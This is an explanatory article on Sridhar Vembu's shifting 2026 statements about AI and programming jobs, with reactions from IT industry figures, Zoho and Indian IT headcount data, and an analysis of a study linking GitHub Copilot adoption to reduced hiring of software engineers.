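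Arvind Swamy, an actor and entrepreneur, accepted that the work would survive but expected the headcount and arbitrage model to break. Under that model, IT services companies supply engineers at wages far below those in their clients' countries. He thought architecture, knowledge of the client's field and "AI-governed delivery" would keep their value. In Mahamkali's account of how the model might break, a client asks for the same work sooner and for less money, and the supplier expects one engineer to deliver what a small team did before. This argument is the closest of all the replies to Vembu's position, and it is more precise about who is at risk. It applies less directly to Zoho, which charges for subscriptions rather than engineers' time.

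The heads of the large IT services companies disagreed. K Krithivasan, chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services, told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that he foresaw no "significant shrinkage" in software engineering jobs, because clients' systems are complex and somebody has to fit the parts together (Das, 2026, *TCS CEO sees no major shrinkage of jobs due to AI*). Salil Parekh of Infosys put the opportunity in AI services at $300 billion. Both men were defending the industry that pays them. Revenue from AI services could also grow without a matching growth in staff, as Swamy predicted.

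Harveen Singh Chadha called Vembu's statement "a bit extreme" but thought it wise to start thinking about "Plan C and D", because the next five years would be tough. In practice, he agreed with Vembu, since thinking about a fallback is hardly different from considering another livelihood. Of the two, only Chadha gave a time frame.

Vembu gave his nearest thing to an answer within two weeks. On 17 February, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Jobs Are Going to Be Created. We Just Don't Know Where* that he had told the New Delhi summit that AI would ultimately create more jobs than it eliminated, and that engineers' roles would move closer to solving customers' problems. In the interview the next day, he said the evidence so far suggested that "jobs have not gone away". He added that machines had destroyed weaving jobs, but nobody could have imagined the other textile jobs that followed. Shinde (2026)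 reported in *AI-driven coding has made dramatic gains* that he said talk of job losses might be a bit hyped, and that employment "may go up" if businesses used cheaper software to solve ten times as many problems.

This differs markedly from 6 February, when he stressed that the weavers gained nothing. Both claims were true of textiles in Britain, but his view of programmers' prospects did change. In eleven days he went from being unable to assert that their jobs would hold steady to expecting AI to add jobs overall, and he cited no new evidence from that period. He still told the interviewer that "nobody can really know" and that the truth would emerge over time.

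### Advice to become a domain expert

A month before the February post, Vembu had given aspiring engineers more conventional advice, which was to become "strong domain experts in some specialised domains". He thought this was the safest path. Domain expertise means knowledge of the field a program serves. For example, an engineer who knows payroll can see that an AI-written program runs but miscalculates the final salary of someone who resigned mid-month with unused leave, an error that an engineer who knows only the programming language could miss.

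Business Today's *At what cost?* (2026) reports that he gave this advice in January while discussing his worry that AI would reduce the need for junior engineers. He also said that core technical work on algorithms, protocols and foundational systems would continue, but with fewer people. In the same discussion, he suggested that caring for the environment, children and the elderly, or offering spiritual guidance, could become more valuable than writing code. His February post repeated the idea of livelihoods outside software but left out the advice about domain expertise.

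On 19 April he returned to domain expertise in a post about what he tells Zoho's engineers. Business Today's *Don't obsess over coding* (2026) quotes him as calling programming skills "the foundation" that "we definitely don't want to lose", while "deep domain knowledge is what customers pay for". He added that customers also pay for reliability, security, support and compliance. He wrote that AI produced a working prototype much faster, but a finished product needed much more, and AI could not speed up every stage. He therefore told his technical teams not to obsess over programmer productivity and to use AI to give customers a better experience.

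LatestLY also attributes to Vembu the conclusion that AI cannot sit in a compliance meeting and explain its code. It probably confused him with Anotida Msiiwa, whom Business Today quotes directly as saying this in a reply to Vembu. Another respondent, the American engineer Paul Maddison, warned that an AI given careless instructions fills the gaps with assumptions that reviewers struggle to spot in a large change. Domain knowledge helps with that too, because an engineer who has it knows what the instructions need to cover.

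The April post is gentler than February's. Vembu told engineers how to "thrive", and his point about finished products weakens the case he had built on an app and a compiler. He also conceded much of what Vempati and Saini had said. But his April advice was about how engineers who already had jobs at Zoho could remain useful, while in February he was addressing everyone who lives by writing code, including people whose employers may not need them as domain experts.

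Advice that works for one engineer may also fail if everyone follows it. A company that sells accounting software needs people who understand tax, but it won't need ten times as many just because ten times as many programmers have studied it. Programmers would also compete with accountants, who already know the field and can now ask an AI to write the code. Vembu did not promise in the April post that the number of engineers would stay the same or grow, and in January he had expected even the core technical roles to shrink.

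By 29 October, Vembu's wording was again close to what he had used in February. Writing about everyone who works on a computer, he predicted a painful rebalancing of the economy. IANS reports that he said the only thing to do was "to accept that it is coming and be prepared for it".

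## Software hiring at Zoho and in India

In 2026 Vembu gave three reasons why software companies were creating so few jobs: AI does some of the work, AI uses up money that would have paid wages, and the world may already have most of the software it wants to buy. The prospects of a graduate looking for a first job depend on which reason is right. If the problem is money spent on AI, hiring could pick up again once servers became cheap, but that is much less likely if AI has taken over the tasks that beginners used to do.

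### What Vembu said about jobs in 2026

In January he wrote that AI "makes senior architects more productive and reduces the need for junior engineers". Architects are the engineers who decide how the parts of a large program fit together. According to Business Today, he reasoned that using AI well takes a deep understanding of both the business and the technology, which engineers usually gain through years of practice. But he added that without junior engineers, "we don't get to train the next generation of architects".

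No single company has much reason to prevent a future shortage of architects by training beginners. Training a beginner costs money now, and a competitor can hire the person away later. A company can instead train nobody and try to recruit architects from other companies, but this works only as long as most of them keep training. Any shortage would take years to appear, so current figures can show whether companies hire fewer juniors but not whether they will run out of architects.

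In May, Vembu commented on layoffs after the healthcare software company Innovaccer had just announced its third round. It affected about 340 people in India and the United States and was part of a move to an "AI-native" structure. Republic World's *Is AI The Real Reason Behind Global Layoffs?* quotes his reply that blaming AI is "convenient" and "as an added bonus, makes a company look visionary". He attributed the layoffs to "rising cost pressures", which he said Zoho also felt, but gave no figures for any company. This is compatible with his January post, since a company can stop recruiting juniors because of AI and dismiss existing staff because it is short of money.

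On 2 August Vembu wrote that Zoho had laid nobody off but was "not creating new jobs either", according to Business Today's *IT industry isn't creating enough jobs anymore* (2026). Money that would have gone to new employees was going to AI and to data centres, where servers and memory had become much more expensive. He also asked whether the "over-saturated global software market" needed a lot more software. Deccan Chronicle's *AI, Data Centre Costs Slowing IT Hiring* adds that he expected "much slower" growth, as in any commodity industry, and that large customers were moving their IT budgets to AI.

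On 13 October, Vembu announced that Zoho's staff would get no annual pay rise, and apologised. Prokerala's *Zoho freezes pay hikes as AI-driven costs rise dramatically* quotes him as calling the outlook for software jobs in general "grim" and saying that Zoho's employee count had not grown for 18 months. He attributed the company's higher costs to a fourfold increase in server prices and rapidly growing use of AI. Kanchwala (2026), in *Zoho Skips 2026 Salary Hikes As AI Costs Surge*, put the statement about employee numbers under the heading "No hiring for 18 months". This goes further than Vembu did, because a company whose headcount is steady still has to replace people who leave. If Zoho lost 12.7 per cent of its staff a year, the rate at Infosys, it would need about 2,400 recruits a year to stay the same size.

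Two days later, Business Today's *Layoffs are ‘normal in SaaS’* (2026) reported that when AI allows a smaller team, Zoho retrains the employees the team no longer needs to work on new products or help customers. The remark probably referred to the American software company Airtable. Airtable's new owner was cutting a large portion of the company's workforce, according to Tech Times UK's *Bending Spoons Axes 'Large Portion' of Airtable Team* (2026).

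Calling layoffs normal was a change of tone for Vembu. In November 2024 Freshworks, another SaaS company with large operations in India, announced that it would cut 660 jobs, about 13 per cent of its staff. The Week's *'Shareholders should come last'* (2024) covered Vembu's criticism, and CX Today's *Zoho CEO on Freshworks Layoffs* (2024) quotes him calling the cuts "naked greed, nothing less". He objected that Freshworks had a billion dollars in cash, was growing at 20 per cent and was making a cash profit. By that standard Zoho would find layoffs hard to defend, since it calls itself profitable and reported revenue growth of 20 per cent for 2025. Zoho had announced no layoffs by mid-October 2026, but Vembu was by then promising only to "work hard to avoid mass layoffs", whereas in 2023 he had been willing to run losses for a time to prevent them.

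In his post of 29 October, about one person doing the work of ten, Vembu returned to how AI affects programming work. IANS reports that he did not expect the other 90 per cent to be left with "no work at all", because new industries could afford engineers. That fits poorly with the saturated market he had described in August. Both could be true if companies have bought all the standard software they want but still lack programs made for their own needs. The new jobs would then be mostly at those customers rather than at software vendors like Zoho.

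### Which figures would reveal each cause

If AI is doing programmers' work, companies should be producing more software per employee, and hiring should fall most in jobs that are mostly writing code. Hiring should also fall more at companies that adopt AI than at similar companies that don't. A fall in hiring across the whole industry is weak evidence of this, because high interest rates or a slump in orders would have the same effect.

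If AI spending is crowding out wages, servers and AI subscriptions should take up a growing share of a company's revenue and wages a shrinking share, and hiring should recover when hardware prices drop. Wages can be crowded out even if a company's engineers never use AI, because worldwide demand for AI has helped make servers expensive, and a company like Zoho has to buy them to run its customers' email and accounts.

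In a maturing market, revenue and customer numbers would grow more slowly, companies would face pressure to cut prices, and those that make little use of AI would stop hiring too.

### Zoho's own numbers

Founding Fuel's *Zoho's new CEO, same grounded playbook* put Zoho's headcount at more than 18,000 in 2025. A Zoho press release of 18 February 2026 and Forrester's *ZohoDay 2026* (2026) both put it at 19,000. These figures are too rounded to confirm that the headcount stopped growing around April 2025, as Vembu's 18-month figure implies, but they are consistent with it.

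Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Zoho have?* (2026) gives a much higher count of 29,969 for June 2026. Revelio uses online career profiles, so its count may include interns, contractors and former employees who never updated their profiles. The trend is more useful than the total. Revelio's count rose by 19.9 per cent from 2023 to 2026, but by only 2.2 per cent in the year to June 2026. This supports Vembu's account that Zoho grew and then almost stopped growing.

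Zoho's revenue rose by 20 per cent in 2025 and its number of customers by 32 per cent, according to its release. Its staff was roughly constant for most of the year, so revenue per employee must have risen considerably. AI may have contributed, but so may price increases or people hired in 2023 and 2024 who had by then learned their jobs.

The same growth suggests that the market was not saturated, at least for Zoho in 2025. But the number of customers grew faster than revenue, so the average customer paid about 9 per cent less than the year before, which is some sign of pressure. Forrester notes that Zoho now grows faster in regions such as India, Africa and Latin America than in established markets, which would lower the average even if no price changed.

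The pay freeze is the most direct evidence of crowding out, though it rests on Vembu's explanation of his own decision, and the reports quote no sums. Vembu's reasons also included the uncertain outlook for software, according to Malik's *Zoho pauses pay hikes, trims marketing spend* (2026). The amounts could well be large. The SaaS company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code by April 2026, or just over $10,000 a year. Spending that much on each Zoho engineer would equal about an eighth of the company's revenue per employee, which is about $79,000, and that excludes the cost of servers. Some of the AI spending is also Zoho's choice. According to Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why Zoho Won't Chase AI Investment Bubble* (2026), Vembu said in June that the company would stay out of the data-centre boom but was investing in reinforcement learning,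 a way of training AI by trial and error, and in compiler tools for verifying AI output.

### The large IT services companies

India's five largest IT services companies had 16,055 more employees at the end of September 2026 than at the end of March, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The increase is small, equal to about 1.4 per cent of the staff at the three companies in the table below and less than that for all five. In *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*, Das (2026) reports experts' caution that the increase does not necessarily mean steady demand has returned.

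Much of the growth came in the July to September quarter. The figures for Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) come from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), which gives the increase as 4,258 in its text but 4,458 in its headline. The Infosys figures come from EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026), and the HCLTech figures come from Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) gives revenue growth adjusted for exchange rates.

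| Company | Staff on 30 September 2026 | Added in the quarter | Growth in staff | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | 4,258 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Infosys | 332,542 | 4,480 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | 6,450 | 2.9% | 2.3% |

Staff grew slightly faster than revenue at all three companies in this quarter. If AI were already replacing their engineers on a large scale, one would expect the opposite. One quarter is weak evidence, because new graduates join in batches and spend their first months in training, before clients pay for their work. Revenue also understates the work done if prices are falling, and Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists AI-led pressure on prices among the factors weakening demand. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, credits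 AI-led productivity measures with helping to protect profit margins.

Headcount grew more slowly over the full year. Infosys had only 551 more employees than in September 2025, and HCLTech had 3,699 more, an increase of 1.6 per cent. HCLTech's headcount fell by 3,292 in the June quarter before it jumped.

In January, Vembu was worried about freshers, as Indian companies call recruits straight from college. TCS hired 10,000 of them in the September quarter. HCLTech hired 6,136, up from 1,056 in the previous quarter and 1,712 in the one before that. Graduate recruitment is seasonal, but that can't fully explain the rise, since HCLTech's overall headcount increase was its largest in 16 quarters, including earlier September quarters. These companies are still hiring beginners, though they could be hiring fewer than they would have without AI, which can't be determined from headcounts alone.

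HCLTech also scheduled its annual pay rises for 1 October, less than two weeks before Vembu announced Zoho's freeze. Crowding out would produce this contrast, because a SaaS company has to run its customers' software on servers it pays for, while an IT services company does much of its work on its clients' systems and so suffers less when servers become expensive. But this compares only two companies, which differ in many other ways.

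Goldman Sachs estimated in July 2026 that 8 to 12 per cent of jobs in India face a meaningful risk of substitution by AI, while AI would complement 42 to 48 per cent, according to IANS's *Nearly half of India’s workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool*. Business Today's *AI could boost India's productivity more than it cuts jobs* (2026) notes that the estimate leaves out farm workers. Santanu Sengupta, the bank's chief India economist, said in August that widespread job losses were unlikely but that some service jobs could suffer, according to Business Today's *AI may reshape Indian jobs but physical work could offer some protection* (2026).

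These are projections based on the tasks in each occupation, and nobody has yet observed the losses. They are also averages across a workforce that includes many manual workers, so they could be right even if programmers fared badly. HRKatha reports that Goldman expects employment to fall most among clerical staff and next most among professionals, who in occupational statistics normally include software developers.

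### Companies that adopted Copilot

The best evidence on whether AI itself reduces hiring comes from companies outside India. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), Raymond and Dillon studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. They presented the results at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

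Comparing companies before and after they bought Copilot would be misleading. They employed 1.8 per cent more software engineers after adoption, but that number had already been growing, presumably because expanding companies buy more tools. Raymond and Dillon needed a factor that led companies to adopt Copilot but was unrelated to their hiring plans.

The study covers 5,425 companies with about 45 million workers, all customers of GitHub Enterprise, a service for managing code that is not itself an AI tool. It relies on the dates when their contracts came up for review, which were set before Copilot for companies went on sale in January 2023. GitHub's salespeople could offer Copilot at the review, so companies with early review dates tended to adopt it sooner. If the dates were otherwise unrelated to hiring, any difference in hiring after a review should be due to Copilot.

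A review raised the share of companies using Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points. It also lowered hiring for technical jobs by an average of 0.087 on a logarithmic scale across all companies, including the majority whose decision the review did not change. Dividing the second number by the first gives the effect on companies that adopted Copilot because of the review: −0.087/0.193 = −0.45. Since e^(−0.45) is about 0.64, those companies hired 36 per cent fewer technical staff than they otherwise would have. The estimate is imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 3 to 65 per cent.

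Hiring of software engineers fell by about 35 per cent, while Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change for systems and infrastructure engineers, who do less coding. Accountants and financial analysts served as a check, since AI in general could affect them but Copilot should not, and their hiring did not respond either. One would expect this pattern if AI had caused the fall, because a general slump or budget squeeze would probably have affected the other groups too.

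Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45 per cent, with an interval from 1 to 85 per cent. This supports Vembu's January post but suggests a different emphasis. Once Raymond and Dillon accounted for how much of each job was coding, being junior made no detectable difference by itself. Beginners lost out because companies give them so much of the coding. Junior hiring for systems and infrastructure did not change detectably. A beginner whose job involved less coding might therefore be safer, which fits Vembu's advice to learn a specialised field.

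The study found no detectable change in departures, but a company can lay nobody off and still offer far fewer jobs to people outside it. In 2022 the average company in the sample hired 2.46 per cent of its workforce each month and lost 1.80 per cent, so it was growing by almost 8 per cent a year. If hiring for all jobs fell by 36 per cent and departures stayed the same, it would shrink by almost 3 per cent a year without dismissing anybody. However, the study did not detect a fall in technical headcount after 12 months, and some of the people these companies did not hire may have found work elsewhere.

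The result is limited as evidence about India. All the companies are headquartered in the Americas or Europe, so neither Zoho nor TCS is among them. Almost all have staff in more than one country, and the data may well include their Indian offices, but the results do not report them separately. Indian engineers also earn much less than American ones, while AI subscriptions and servers cost about the same everywhere, so using AI instead of an engineer saves an employer less in India.

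For IT services companies, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. An American bank that hires fewer programmers might hand more work to TCS, or it might use Copilot to do work it used to send to India. The supplier also has less reason to use fewer engineers where clients still pay for each one. The September 2026 figures for freshers (new graduates) show no collapse like the one in the study, though they cover a later period and have no comparison group.

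Raymond and Dillon describe early effects from 2023 and 2024, when Copilot mostly suggested code to programmers. The agents that impressed Vembu from late 2025 can do much more, so the effect on hiring could now be larger. It could also be smaller if cheaper software has since brought in new customers.

Zoho is more like the companies in the study than TCS is, because its engineers write software that Zoho owns, and it gains directly if fewer engineers can do the work. Zoho's flat headcount with no layoffs is roughly what one would expect from the study. But the fourfold rise in server prices would have had the same effect, and Zoho's figures do not show how much of the hiring slowdown was due to AI and how much to server prices.
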